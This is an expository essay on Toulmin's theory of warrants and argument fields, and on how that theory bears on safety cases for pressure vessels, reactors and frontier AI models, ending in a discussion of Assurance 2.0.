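# Field-dependent standards of argument and safety claims in fields without settled warrants

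## What are warrants, backing and safety cases?

In argumentation theory, the study of how people support and attack claims with reasons, a warrant is a general rule that entitles someone to draw a certain kind of conclusion from a certain kind of fact. The term comes from *The Uses of Argument* (1958) by the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin. He thought that formal logic poorly described how people defend their claims, and took the law court as a better model. The book's best-known thesis is that the standards for judging an argument depend on its field, so a proof in geometry and a prosecution for murder can both succeed by passing different tests.

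Safety claims are arguments. The builder of a reactor or an aircraft has to persuade someone else that it is safe enough, using tests, calculations and records as evidence. In older industries, people largely agree on what conclusions such evidence justifies. Developers of the most capable AI systems now make similar claims, but there is much less agreement about what their evidence justifies, which is why a theory of argument from the 1950s is relevant to AI safety.

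### The challenger's questions

Toulmin starts with a speaker who asserts something and a challenger who asks, "What have you got to go on?" The assertion is the claim, and the facts the speaker gives in answer are the data, which Toulmin later also called grounds. If the challenger disputes the facts, the two need a preliminary argument to settle them.

Even if the speaker and the challenger agree on the facts, the challenger can still ask how the speaker gets from those facts to the claim. More facts won't help, because the same question would come up about them. The speaker needs to give a warrant, which is a general statement that licenses the step, roughly of the form "given data like these, one may take it that a claim like this is true".

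The stock example concerns the nationality of a man called Harry under the law of the 1950s. The claim is that Harry is a British subject, the datum is that he was born in Bermuda, and the warrant connecting them is that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject. A datum is evidence for a claim only given a warrant, and with a different warrant the same datum can support a different claim. ICAR's *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)*, a reference entry from a French research laboratory, gives a second warrant, about Bermuda's hot and humid summers, under which Harry's birthplace supports the claim that he knows how to behave in a subtropical climate.

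If a challenger asks why anyone should believe the rule, the answer is the backing. For Harry, the backing is the British nationality statutes. Other warrants need other kinds of backing. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in the *Introduction* to a collection of essays on Toulmin's model, list a statute, a system of biological classification and the statistics of a census. Toulmin's example of the census kind is Petersen, who is a Swede and therefore almost certainly not a Roman Catholic.

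That "almost certainly" is a qualifier, a word or number that shows how strongly the data support the claim. Some warrants allow "necessarily", and many allow only "probably" or "presumably". Harry is only "presumably" a British subject because the rule does not hold if both his parents were aliens or if he has since become an American citizen. Toulmin calls such an exception a rebuttal. ICAR points out that a qualifier should correspond to definite rebuttals. If a writer can name no circumstance that would defeat the claim, "presumably" only softens its tone.

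The argument goes from Harry's birth in Bermuda to the claim that he is presumably a British subject. The warrant for this step is the general rule about men born there, and the backing for the rule is the nationality statutes. The conclusion does not hold if both his parents were aliens or he has changed nationality. In practice, speakers state the data and leave the warrant unstated. Toulmin compares the distinction between data and warrants to the one courts draw between questions of fact and questions of law.

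### Why a warrant is not one more premise

Hitchcock (2002) argues in *Toulmin's Warrants* that treating a warrant as an unstated premise, as people who have studied logic may be inclined to do, loses what was valuable in the idea. Adding "everyone born in Bermuda is a British subject" to the premises makes the argument about Harry an ordinary syllogism. On Hitchcock's reading, Harry's nationality follows from his birthplace in accordance with that rule, not from the rule itself.

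Hitchcock argues that this distinction is more than verbal. If the argument lacked only a premise, the weakest one that would close the gap is "it is not the case that Harry was born in Bermuda and yet is not a British subject." Adding it makes the argument formally valid, but nobody thinks the speaker was relying on it. The speaker was relying on something that would apply equally to Jane, Sarah or George if they had been born there. A rule would cover them automatically, whereas a gap-filling premise need not mention them.

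People who look for a missing premise also assume that there is exactly one. Take the argument that the law should permit marijuana because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. The unstated rule may be that anything no more dangerous than alcohol should be legal if alcohol is, or it may be the much broader rule that anything no more dangerous than some legal thing should be legal. There may be no fact about which rule the arguer assumed. Hitchcock therefore recommends asking whether any of the rules that would license the step is justified, which makes finding the warrant part of judging the argument.

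In 1984 the argumentation theorists van Eemeren, Grootendorst and Kruiger objected that in practice nobody can tell data and warrants apart. Hitchcock tried to do so in 50 arguments drawn at random from scholarly books in a university library and had no difficulty with 49 of them. Because Hitchcock did the sorting, the result is better evidence that the distinction is workable than that two independent readers would sort the same way. It is still better evidence than the invented example the objectors relied on.

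Hitchcock concedes that a statement's wording doesn't settle whether it is data or a warrant. "All the children in this class have been vaccinated" is data when it reports what a nurse found on checking, but a warrant when it licenses a teacher to infer that a particular child has been vaccinated. Similarly, in engineering, "Pumps of this type last ten years" may summarise how past pumps did, or it may entitle a buyer to rely on the next one. Someone has to justify going from the record of past pumps to relying on a new one.

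An argument can either use a warrant or establish one. A warrant-using argument applies a rule that people already accept. For example, a lawyer infers Harry's nationality from his birthplace without defending the nationality statutes. A warrant-establishing argument has the rule as its conclusion. An engineer who runs a hundred pumps until they fail, to learn whether a one-week test predicts a ten-year life, is arguing for a warrant that other engineers may later use without defending it. *Toulmin's Field-dependency Thesis and the Threat of Relativism* (Pineau, 2013) quotes a passage in which Toulmin expected the procedure for establishing warrants to differ a good deal between fields. How a new field gets its first warrants is a large, separate question.

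If we demanded the credentials of every warrant on sight, Toulmin wrote, "argument could scarcely begin". A settled warrant is one that competent people in a field accept without asking for its backing each time. Its reliability is a separate matter of how often it leads from true data to a true claim, so people can accept an unreliable warrant or keep questioning a reliable one.

### What stays the same and what varies

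According to Toulmin's field-dependence thesis, arguments in every field share the same layout of data, warrant and claim, and the words that grade claims, such as "cannot", "probably" and "must", have the same force. The criteria for using those words, the warrants, and the backing for the warrants vary by field. Which facts count as relevant data also varies, because a fact needs a warrant to be relevant.

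The force of a word, in this sense, is what a speaker does by using it, and its criteria are what make using it appropriate. The clearest example is "cannot", whose force is always to rule something out. *Modality and its Conversational Backgrounds in the Reconstruction of Argumentation* (Rocci, 2008) collects Toulmin's examples and describes the pattern behind them, in which the nature of something means you must rule out a certain course or face a particular kind of failure.

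- In a physical case, your physique being what it is, you cannot lift that weight alone. You would try in vain.
- In a legal case, the by-laws being what they are, you cannot smoke in this railway compartment. You would succeed perfectly well in smoking, and you would have broken a rule.
- A mathematical case fits the same pattern. Given what whole numbers are, you cannot write the square root of two as a fraction. Anyone who supposes otherwise ends in a contradiction.

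All three speakers rule something out, but each claim needs a different kind of support. A strongman's failure can be evidence about physical strength, a proof can establish a claim about the square root of two, and the by-laws determine what the railway forbids.

"Probably" works in a similar way. On Toulmin's account, to say that something is probably so is to assert it guardedly. A doctor and a historian both use the word this way, though a clinical trial may entitle the doctor to use it and two letters that agree may entitle the historian.

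Rocci identifies a real flaw in this account. A speaker might support "John can lift 100 kilograms" by describing John's build, saying they had watched him do it, or reporting what his trainer said. The evidence is different each time, but "can" always refers to John's body. Toulmin therefore conflated the criteria of the word with the grounds of the argument. Rocci concludes that only words about the state of the evidence, such as "probably" and "presumably", directly express how premises bear on a conclusion. This correction does not affect the qualifier in Toulmin's layout, but it matters when reading a safety document, because "this machine cannot exceed its speed limit" describes the machine, and a separate word is needed to express how well the evidence supports that claim.

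Pineau takes "depends on the field" to mean that each field decides for itself whether a warrant is acceptable, so two fields may accept the same warrant for unrelated reasons. In an example Pineau borrows, the warrant is the rule that a nude painting of a woman is immoral. A religious community might back this rule with its moral code, and a feminist critic might back it with the claim that such pictures subordinate women. Hitchcock and Verheij locate field-dependence in the backing, while Pineau finds it in every part of the layout. The difference matters little here, since on both readings a rule's authority comes from the field.

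Nobody disputes that chemists and judges look at different evidence. The more radical claim, according to *On Toulmin's Fields And Wittgenstein's Later Views On Logic* (2002), is that the norms connecting evidence to conclusion also vary between fields, so no single abstract model covers all good arguments. Toulmin illustrates this in *Reasoning in Theory and Practice* (2004) with the O.J. Simpson case. A criminal court acquitted Simpson of murder, but he still had to pay a large sum to the victims' dependants, because the law sets different standards of proof for different proceedings. Standards also change over time within a field. Toulmin adds that the rigour that satisfied the Greek mathematician Theaetetus would not have satisfied Gauss.

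Toulmin first stated the thesis too strongly. Hitchcock uses the case of a jealous husband who sees his wife walking to the bus stop with a colleague and infers an affair. The husband's warrant is a bad generalisation about human behaviour, and it belongs to no organised body of knowledge. Hitchcock argues from this that some warrants come from specialised fields, others from common experience, and a few from pure logic. This weaker version is easier to defend, and it is enough for safety claims, where the rules in dispute are specialised. Toulmin's readers still disagree about what counts as a field and whether the thesis allows outsiders to criticise a field's standards.

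### Safety cases and the place of the accepted rule

A safety case is an organised set of reasons, backed by evidence, for believing that a particular use of a system in a particular setting is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) takes this definition from British defence practice. A safety case has four components: objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope outside which the case does not hold. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, so the developer has the burden of proof. The nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicle industries all use safety cases.

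Before safety cases, assurance in industries such as energy and transport mostly meant following design rules for the product. Arguments of this older type show most clearly where an accepted rule fits in an argument. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that a steel pressure vessel, a tank for holding steam or compressed gas, is safe to run at its working pressure. A simplified argument might go as follows.

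| Part of the layout | The pressure vessel |
|---|---|
| Data | The steel and the wall thickness meet the design code, and the vessel held water at well above working pressure without leaking. |
| Qualifier and claim | Presumably, the vessel is safe to run at its working pressure. |
| Warrant | One may take a vessel that meets the code and passes the pressure test to be safe at its working pressure. |
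| Backing | Strength calculations, tests in which engineers burst sample vessels, and the service record of vessels built to the same code. |
| Rebuttal | Unless corrosion has thinned the wall, or the operator means to run the vessel hotter than the code allows. |

An inspector who doubts the conclusion will usually question the data (was the gauge accurate?) or the rebuttals (how much corrosion is there?). The argument is so short because the warrant rarely comes up. It is in the code, and the inspector and the manufacturer both learned it in training.

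After accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, critics objected that following design rules gave developers little reason to think through the safety of the whole system. Safety cases emerged in response. As Buhl and colleagues describe them, safety cases must be about an outcome, so it is not enough to show that the developer complied with a standard or ran the best available tests. The developer must also explain why the evidence suffices. In Toulmin's terms, the developer must state the warrant, so that a reviewer can ask for its backing. Safety cases have spread, and practitioners mostly think they work, but there is little empirical evidence either way, and critics say they can produce false assurance.

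Frontier AI systems are general-purpose AI systems at least as capable as the most advanced ones in existence. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example safety case for such a system. It uses an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause the harm even if it tried. The objective is to keep the yearly chance that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million. The evidence includes test results, reports from outside experts who tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, and a forecast of how much the model might improve after release. The developer uses this evidence to argue that the model stays below certain "red lines" of capability.

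The data and the claim fit easily into Toulmin's layout. The warrant would have to be something like "a model that stays below these red lines on these tests may be taken to carry less than a one-in-ten-million yearly risk of mass death." Buhl and colleagues do not assert any such rule. They offer the sketch as an illustration only, say they do not claim that a case of this kind would be sound, and describe the methodology for frontier AI safety cases as still at an early stage. Such a warrant would have no backing comparable to the pressure vessel's code, which has a long record of service.

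Toulmin saw that a missing warrant does more damage than missing data. He observed that someone who rejects every rule for reasoning from the past to the future makes rational prediction impossible for himself, however many facts he collects. He concluded more generally that where people are not prepared to work with warrants of some kind, they cannot rationally assess arguments at all. A developer can always run more tests on a model, but if nobody yet accepts a rule that leads from such tests to a claim of safety, it is unclear what would entitle anyone to draw that conclusion from them.

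## What makes something a field, and can a field's standards be wrong?

If the standards for an argument come from its field, as Toulmin held, it matters whether frontier AI safety is a field, and what follows if it is one but its standards are bad. The companies and researchers who claim that a model is safe are also working out what counts as showing that it is. It would be worrying if nobody else could tell them they had got this wrong.

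### Rival definitions of a field

Toulmin gave several definitions of a field and never reconciled them. The most explicit, in *The Uses of Argument*, puts two arguments in the same field when their data are of the same "logical type" and their conclusions are too. He didn't define a logical type, but his examples include reports of past and present events, predictions, verdicts of criminal guilt and axioms of geometry. *Toulmin's Logical Types*, a critique of the idea, argues that he cannot have meant all predictions to share a type. We judge a forecast about a tennis match by different standards from a forecast of what happens when an aircraft engine loses power. The types must therefore be narrower, but we seem to need to know an argument's field before we can say which narrow type its statements belong to, which would make the definition circular.

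A typical safety argument about a frontier model uses reports of past tests to predict how the model will behave after release. If logical types are broad, AI safety belongs to the same field as tennis forecasting. If they are narrow, we have to decide whether AI safety is a field before we can apply the definition. Pineau notes that Toulmin dropped the term in his later books and advises his readers to do the same.

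Toulmin's clearest examples of fields are academic disciplines, and many readers have equated the two, but Pineau shows that he also had other examples. One is the argument that Harry's hair isn't black because it is red. Toulmin assigned this argument to a special field, although arguments about hair colour don't belong to any one discipline. In a later textbook, *An Introduction to Reasoning*, Toulmin, Richard Rieke and Allan Janik also recognised broad areas of common experience in which everyone reasons on an equal footing. Frontier AI safety is a borderline case of a discipline. It has specialists and a literature, but the specialists come from machine learning, computer security, risk analysis and elsewhere, and they bring different ideas of what good evidence looks like.

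In the early 1980s, when argument fields were a main topic at argumentation conferences, some theorists defined a field by its audience or community. That definition makes it too easy for frontier AI safety to count as a field. A company's board, a regulator and a group of machine-learning researchers might all read the same safety case, and each would be a separate field, so a developer could change the standards that apply to the case by choosing a different reader.

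In *Purpose, Argument Fields, And Theoretical Justification*, the communication scholar Robert Rowland (2006) argues that a shared purpose leads people to build the rest of a field. On his account, people who face a common problem choose a subject matter, develop tests for evidence, set up organisations and keep the methods that help. Pineau, responding to an earlier version of this view, objects that two groups can share a purpose but have hardly any data or warrants in common, and that scholars in one discipline can have different purposes.

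Purpose is nevertheless the most informative test for AI safety. The shared problem is how to tell whether a model is safe enough to release. But Rowland says a field can go wrong when its members have several purposes, because their methods then develop in several directions, with no agreement on which matters most. He thinks this happened in psychology and sociology. Money can add a further purpose, because researchers may choose approaches that attract funding over ones that solve the problem. AI developers have a competing purpose, which is to release the model. If a testing method stays in use because it lets companies release on time, its continued use is poor evidence that it detects dangerous models.

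Toulmin, Rieke and Janik also connect fields with forums, the places where people argue. Their examples range from the breakfast table and the street corner to law courts and scientific meetings. They say people develop forums to resolve disputes. A court, for example, has rules about who may speak, what counts as evidence and who decides. AI safety researchers have scientific meetings, but the claim that a particular model is safe enough may go to a company's managers, a government institute or the public, which share no procedure for settling disagreements. Judged by whether it has a forum for resolving disputes, AI safety research looks more like a field than the making of safety claims does.

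Rowland concluded that the definitions were complementary, each picking out one aspect of a field. Martínez García (2024), in *Toulmin’s ‘argument fields’*, doubts that Toulmin wanted a working definition. On this reading, Toulmin used "field" to attack the idea that one formal model fits all good arguments, rather than to sort arguments.

Martínez García gives three kinds of evidence for this. Toulmin's examples range in scale from the whole of common sense to discussions of sport. Toulmin said his aim in the book was strictly philosophical and that he had not set out to write a theory of argumentation. He also showed no interest in clarifying the term, even when he spoke at a 1992 conference attended by several people who had argued about it. The evidence is circumstantial, but it explains why decades of work produced no agreed definition.

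If Martínez García is right, nobody needs to establish that AI safety is a field before asking what its arguments have to achieve. Calling it a field also gives nobody authority, and "This is how our field does it" would not count as backing for a warrant. However, Toulmin's claim that standards vary with context still stands on this reading, and that claim leads to the charge of relativism.

### The relativism objection

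Godden (2009) gives the clearest version of the charge in *The Epistemic Utility of Toulmin’s Argument Fields*. Its steps are roughly as follows.

1. Whether an argument is good depends on its warrant, on the backing for that warrant, and on the criteria for using words such as "probably".
2. These vary between fields, so the same argument can be good in one field and bad in another.
3. Every standard for judging arguments belongs to some field.
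4. So anyone who says that one field's standards are better than another's is relying on the standards of some field, and members of the other field can reject the verdict by their own.
5. So nobody can say that an argument or a standard is simply bad. It can only be bad by the standards of a particular field.

The first two steps are fairly harmless. In Godden's example, an argument about the chemical composition of a rock may be adequate in geology but inadequate in gemology, because gemologists tolerate less error. The third step is the problem, because it implies that an astrologer's prophecies rest on astrologically good arguments and that there is nothing more to say about them. Godden calls this result "equal validity", the philosopher Paul Boghossian's term for the doctrine that there are many different but equally valid ways of knowing the world. Toulmin did commit himself to the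 third step, writing that "all the canons" by which people judge arguments depend, in practice, on the field.

The objection is narrower than it may sound because, as Pineau points out, the thesis makes justification relative to a field, but not truth. For example, a logic student in the 1920s could not have justified the claim that the standard axioms of arithmetic are incomplete by citing the general rule that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic is incomplete, because nobody had yet proved the rule. The claim was still true. Conversely, a safety claim can meet every standard that the community accepts even though the model is dangerous.

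The thesis still leaves outsiders some room to criticise a field's arguments. In 1961 the philosopher Raziel Abelson complained that it would make laypeople utterly dependent on specialists. Pineau replies that a layperson only needs to know the relevant standard. If researchers test a drug on 90-year-old men and generalise to the whole population, someone with no training in pharmacology can see that they have broken a rule pharmacologists accept.

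Criticising the rule itself is harder. A zoologist can convince other zoologists that the standards of cryptozoology, the search for creatures such as the Loch Ness monster, are faulty, but cryptozoologists can reject the criticism by their own standards. Toulmin's thesis offers no way to say who is right. On this view, outsiders could catch an AI developer breaking the community's rules but could not show that the rules were bad.

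One might try to avoid the problem by denying that astrology is a field. Pineau considers four ways to do this and finds that none works:

- We could require members of a field to be open to argument. Astrologers can say that they are open to it and have not yet heard a good one.
- We could count only subjects taught in colleges. Some colleges teach homeopathy, and respectable disciplines such as theology and cosmology would still disagree about how the universe began.
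- We could count only sciences. That would exclude law and ethics, which Toulmin counted as fields, and it's unclear what makes something a science.
- We could place homeopathy inside medicine and hold it to medical standards. Homeopaths can deny that those standards bind them.

An AI developer could make the same move as the homeopaths, by denying that the standards of older safety-critical industries apply to its models.

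Pineau concludes that the charge of relativism succeeds, but blames the word "all" in Toulmin's thesis rather than the concept of a field. If even a few standards apply in every field, astrology can fail to meet them. Most replies to the objection are attempts to explain where such standards could come from.

### Do fields supply standards, or only information?

Bermejo-Luque (2004), in *Toulmin's Model of Argument and the Question of Relativism*, denies that fields supply standards at all. She starts from Toulmin's view that the force of words such as "possible" is the same everywhere, while the criteria for using them vary by field. To call something possible is to say that it's worth considering, so someone who calls a thing possible and then refuses to consider it is inconsistent in any field. On her account, arguing is trying to establish how strongly one may assert a claim, and the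 field only affects which reasons are relevant.

Bermejo-Luque also redefines a warrant as the particular conditional "if this reason holds, then so does this claim", rather than a general rule. On her account, an argument is good if its reason and its conditional are both true, or at least highly plausible. Her example is the medical finding that certain inherited mutations are associated with high blood pressure in the lungs, which supports the conditional that if John has such a mutation, he will probably develop the disease. Someone who isn't a physician will find this hard to judge because they lack information, but they can get it the way physicians did.

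Some theorists went further than Toulmin and held that outsiders cannot even understand another field's arguments as arguments. Bermejo-Luque has a good reply. Relativists say that the same argument can be good in one field and bad in another, but to say this they have to recognise it as an argument in both. So people can recognise reasons that they don't find convincing. This doesn't tell them how to judge those reasons, so she also needs her account of warrants.

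Godden, responding to a later version of this paper, makes two objections. The first is that the force of modal words does vary. An engineer may rule out a machine as technically impossible when a theoretical physicist has good reason to consider it. Kant argued that space could not be non-Euclidean, and physicists were right to consider the possibility anyway. Bermejo-Luque could answer that "impossible" here means a specific kind of impossibility, such as physical. Godden says that the criteria are then as constant as the force, because every field is committed to the same criteria for physical impossibility, so either both vary or neither does.

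It's not clear that this works. The engineer rules out building the machine, and the physicist wasn't proposing to build it. The word could have the same force in both cases but apply to different courses of action.

Godden's second objection is that if truth varied by field, a statement accepted in one field would not contradict its denial in another, and relativism about arguments would become relativism about facts. So truth must be the same in every field, and Godden infers that the criteria for it must be the same too. That doesn't follow, because a chemist and a historian can mean the same thing by "true" and still check for it differently.

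But the objection exposes an ambiguity in Bermejo-Luque's claim that fields provide "truth-values", meaning verdicts of true or false. If the members of a field settle what is true, astrology passes again. Pineau similarly argues that whoever settles which warrants are true has in effect set the standards. If the members merely have beliefs that other people can check, the relativism disappears, along with most of the field-dependence. The second reading fits Bermejo-Luque's text better, because she says that a field's reasons always need to be justified by new arguments.

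On that reading, a developer who sets a standard for AI safety is asserting a conditional, such as "if the model failed these tasks, it cannot help an amateur to build a weapon". Anyone may ask whether it is true, but in practice outsiders may lack the evidence to answer. Medical researchers publish the studies that a determined layperson would need, whereas an AI company can keep its test results, and the details of how it ran the tests, to itself.

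### Godden's proposal to judge warrants by their reliability

Godden prefers to evaluate arguments without appealing to fields. He keeps Toulmin's idea of a warrant as a general rule and asks how reliably it leads from true data to true claims. That reliability doesn't depend on who accepts the rule. But how much reliability someone needs can vary, which explains why the gemologist is stricter than the geologist.

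This method works quite well for astrology. Astrologers predict events that other people can observe, so anyone can count how often they are right. The method is less helpful when only the specialists' own techniques can show whether a claim was true, because people who disagree about the field's standards will then also disagree about how to count.

Frontier AI safety is somewhere in between. Suppose a developer relies on the warrant that a model which fails certain tests of dangerous capability will not contribute to serious harm. To measure how reliable this warrant is, we need models for which we know both the test results and what happened afterwards. Suppose there have been 30 such models so far, and the warrant has held for all of them. A warrant that fails one time in ten would still hold in 30 independent cases about 4% of the time (0.9^30). The record therefore cannot confidently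 rule out a failure rate of just under one in ten, even if the next model is like the previous ones. Godden's question is the right one to ask, but we can learn little about rare failures from a short track record.

In his response at the same conference, *Commentary on David Godden's "The Epistemic Utility of Toulmin's Argument Fields"*, Mark Weinstein (2009) agrees that warrants "do the heavy lifting" but doubts that anyone can assess them independently of their field. One of his complaints is that Godden lets the standard depend on the arguer's own goals, which he suggests is relativism at its worst if those goals differ from person to person.

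I think Godden can answer part of this. A warrant is equally reliable for everyone, and only the level of reliability required changes. But disputes about AI safety are often about that required level, and a developer eager to release may accept less than the public would. Rowland suggests a less personal way to set it, by raising the burden of proof as the consequences of being wrong get worse. A low standard makes sense when choosing a treatment for an otherwise untreatable cancer, and a much higher one when a failed action would have grave consequences.

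Weinstein's other main complaint is that Godden leaves out backing. When asked why a warrant deserves acceptance, people usually cite other accepted warrants and permitted procedures, which differ between physics and history, for example. Weinstein grants that formal logic can show some arguments to be bad in any field. But most arguments are neither hopeless nor beyond dispute, and no general theory covers them. He concludes that we can do no better than rely on disciplinary practices that have proved their worth over time.

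He also measures the strength of a warrant by how deeply and broadly it supports other arguments in its field. Weinstein makes a related proposal. Pineau objects to it because astrologers could also claim depth for their theories, and it's unclear who would judge that claim.

Weinstein's advice works for a physical chemist, whose methods have a long track record, but it is much less useful to a community with few proven practices. Such a community can borrow methods from older disciplines, or use its own and admit that they are unproven. On Weinstein's view, it can't treat agreement among its members as a substitute for a track record.

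### Toulmin's answer and Lakatos's objection

Toulmin took up the problem in *Human Understanding* (1972), which he meant to avoid both relativism and the idea of a single fixed standard. He described disciplines as evolving as their members propose new concepts and methods and keep those that help with the discipline's problems. Standards can therefore be wrong in the sense that they are poorly suited to those problems. Rowland reads the book this way and gives the example of phrenology, the study of character from the shape of the skull. It was an important field in the nineteenth century, but now only historians and anthropologists study it.

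The dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine shows how history might settle whether a field's standards are wrong. In *Lakatos, Reason and History*, Forrai describes how Bellarmine challenged Galileo to derive his physics from metaphysical principles. The demand was legitimate by the Aristotelian standards of the time, and Galileo tried and failed to meet it. A relativist would say that each man was right by his own standards. Forrai replies that the history since then suggests the Aristotelian standards were worse. Later generations may return to them, but that possibility does not outweigh the evidence we have. If Forrai is right, standards can depend on history without all being equally good.

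Toulmin's answer is weakest when the members of a discipline disagree about its purpose. He called these cases "cloudy" and said scientists should then compare strategies in light of historical experience and precedent. According to Pineau, the philosopher Harvey Siegel objected that this leaves people with nothing firmer to appeal to than their own judgement. Toulmin planned a further volume on how to appraise concepts rationally, but *A note on Stephen Toulmin as a critic of Kuhn* (2017) observes that it seems never to have appeared.

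The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos attacked Toulmin's *Human Understanding* in *Understanding Toulmin* (1978). Lakatos saw the central problem as how to appraise theories that claim to be scientific. According to Forrai, he recognised three answers. A sceptic denies that some theories are better than others. A "demarcationist", such as Lakatos himself, looks for explicit rules that a lay jury could apply. An elitist thinks that some theories are better but that nobody can write down the criteria, so experienced scientists must judge. Lakatos counted Toulmin as an elitist. Motterlini (2001), in *Reconstructing Lakatos*, even calls philosophies like Toulmin's "neoauthoritarian".

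Forrai thinks Toulmin could fairly protest that he was describing how science works, not telling people whom to obey. Still, without explicit rules, it is left to scientists to judge. Lakatos made three objections to elitism, and Forrai finds a reply to each, but the replies look weaker for AI safety.

Lakatos asked how anyone could identify the elite. A sociologist can pick out physicists, astrologers and stamp collectors as groups, but needs criteria to say which of them to trust on a given question. Forrai answers that people start by trusting parents and teachers without any rules, and these direct them to scientists. In AI safety, the people we already trust may direct us to different experts, and many specialists work for companies whose models they assess.

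Lakatos also said that if the elite's opinion is the measure, every change in its opinion counts as progress. Forrai replies that an elite can later admit a change was a mistake. But suppose an AI company loosens its own safety threshold and its experts approve. If expert approval is the only test, outsiders can't distinguish this from an improvement until the experts change their minds.

Finally, elitism gives no guidance when the elite is divided. Forrai suggests suspending judgement until the experts agree. Scientists can often wait, but someone has to decide whether to release a model. Safety cases help here because they put the burden of proof on the developer, who hasn't met it if competent reviewers remain divided.

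Lakatos still relied partly on elites. He proposed testing rules of scientific method by comparing their results with leading scientists' judgments in particular cases, so someone has to decide who the leading scientists are. The advantage of explicit rules is that other people can apply them. If a community writes down its warrants before it sees the test results and publishes what happened afterwards, outsiders have a way to find out whether its standards are any good.

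Toulmin's test needs that kind of record too, because without it nobody can tell how well a set of standards has worked on the problems it was meant to solve. The test is also slow. Phrenologists could be wrong about skulls for decades before their field died out. If a developer has a bad standard for ruling out mass casualties, the first clear evidence against it could be a disaster that kills many people.

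## How does logical form relate to a field's standards of evidence?

A community that writes down its warrants so that outsiders can check them can state each one as a rule for getting from the data to the claim, as Toulmin did, or add it to the argument as another premise. With enough added premises, the conclusion follows by logic alone, and logic is the same in every field. But judging whether the premises are true still requires the field's standards.

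### One argument written two ways

An argument is formally valid when its form guarantees that true premises give a true conclusion, whatever the premises are about. Toulmin thought few good arguments outside mathematics meet this test. He called most of them "substantial" because their conclusions go beyond the data, as a forecast goes beyond the records behind it. Even some inferences that nobody doubts aren't formally valid. *On Toulmin's Fields And Wittgenstein's Later Views On Logic* quotes one from Wittgenstein, whose lectures Toulmin attended: this man is two metres tall, so he isn't three metres tall. The inference depends on what heights are, which formal logic has no rule about.

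Deductivists hold that a good argument, fully stated, is one whose premises entail its conclusion. They would say the argument about the man has an unstated premise, that nobody has two heights at once.

A safety argument shows the difference better. Suppose a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency worked in all 1,000 tests, and engineers claim that it will fail in fewer than 0.3% of real emergencies. In Toulmin's layout, the datum is the 1,000 successes, and the warrant is that a system that works in n tests in a row may be taken to fail less than 3/n of the time. The backing is a result in probability theory, plus whatever evidence shows that such tests predict performance in service. The claim holds "presumably", unless the tests left out conditions that arise in real emergencies or the testers missed a failure.

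A deductivist would write the argument like this:

1. The system worked in 1,000 tests in a row.
2. The tests were independent of one another and resembled real emergencies.
3. The testers would have noticed any failure.
4. If 2 and 3 are true, a system that fails 0.3% of the time or more does not get through 1,000 tests in a row.
5. Therefore, the system fails less than 0.3% of the time.

Anyone who accepts the first four statements has to accept the fifth. But the fourth isn't quite true, because a system that fails 0.3% of the time would pass about one time in twenty. Toulmin's "presumably" has become a doubt about the fourth premise, and his rebuttals have become the second and third premises.

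The deductive version gives a reviewer a list of everything that has to be true. In Toulmin's version, a rebuttal is easy to leave out, and the argument still looks complete without it. But the deductive list mixes an entry from a test log with a piece of mathematics and an assumption that perhaps nobody has checked. Toulmin's layout keeps these apart and shows that the rule is general, so engineers will reuse it for the next system and someone needs to have established it.

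Toulmin knew that stating the warrant as a premise makes any argument in any field formally valid, so he thought validity told us little about whether the argument was good. In the case of Petersen the Swede, the conclusion follows formally only if the premises include a rule about what people may conclude about Swedes they haven't met, and the census doesn't supply that rule.

Even a statement about one man can work as a rule. *Toulmin's Warrants* includes a proof that "Harry was born in Bermuda" is logically equivalent to the general rule that whatever is true of a man born in Bermuda is true of Harry.

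Not every rule can become a premise, either. In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds a premise saying that it follows. The Tortoise then wants another premise saying that it follows from the larger set, and so on forever. Deductivists can reply that they only need to keep a few rules of logic as rules, and that these are the same in every field. This reply stops the regress, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the reactor tests resembled real emergencies.

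### How Assurance 2.0 divides the work

The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method along deductivist lines for assurance cases, which extend safety cases to other properties such as security. They want each reasoning step to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary" (Bloomfield and Rushby 2020, *Assurance 2.0*). In an inductive step, as they use the term, the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it.

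In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want safety arguments to be deductive, but they don't think this makes safety certain. The premises are only plausible, so the conclusions are too. Philosophers call this position natural language deductivism. The name began as a criticism, but Bloomfield and Rushby adopt it "with pride".

Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, gives two reasons to insist on deductive steps even when the premises are uncertain. First, assurance cases are usually too large for anyone to take in whole, so reviewers have to check them one step at a time. If a step has a gap, either the gap is insignificant and the author could have called the step deductive, or something elsewhere in the case fills the gap and nobody can check the step by itself. Second, there is no good way to estimate the size of a gap.

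There is also a mathematical reason. If an argument is valid, the doubt about its conclusion can't be greater than the sum of the doubts about its premises, where doubt means one minus the probability. With ten premises at 99% each, the conclusion is at least 90% probable. An argument with a gap has no such guarantee, because its conclusion could be unlikely even if all its premises were certain. But the guaranteed minimum falls quickly as premises are added, and with a hundred premises at 99% it is zero. Bloomfield and Rushby once used this sum to calculate confidence in whole cases, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they no longer recommend it for general use because the results are so low.

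Assurance 2.0 places the judgement of evidence at the edges of the argument, where observations first support a claim. Engineers first state what they measured, then argue separately for a useful conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with an example from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes, and found 1.73 bullet holes per square foot on the fuselage but only 1.11 on the engines. All the planes in the sample had come back, so the data showed where a plane could take damage and survive. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting the armour where there were no holes. The measurements were fine, but it would have been a mistake to infer from them that hits to the fuselage were the greater threat to a plane's survival.

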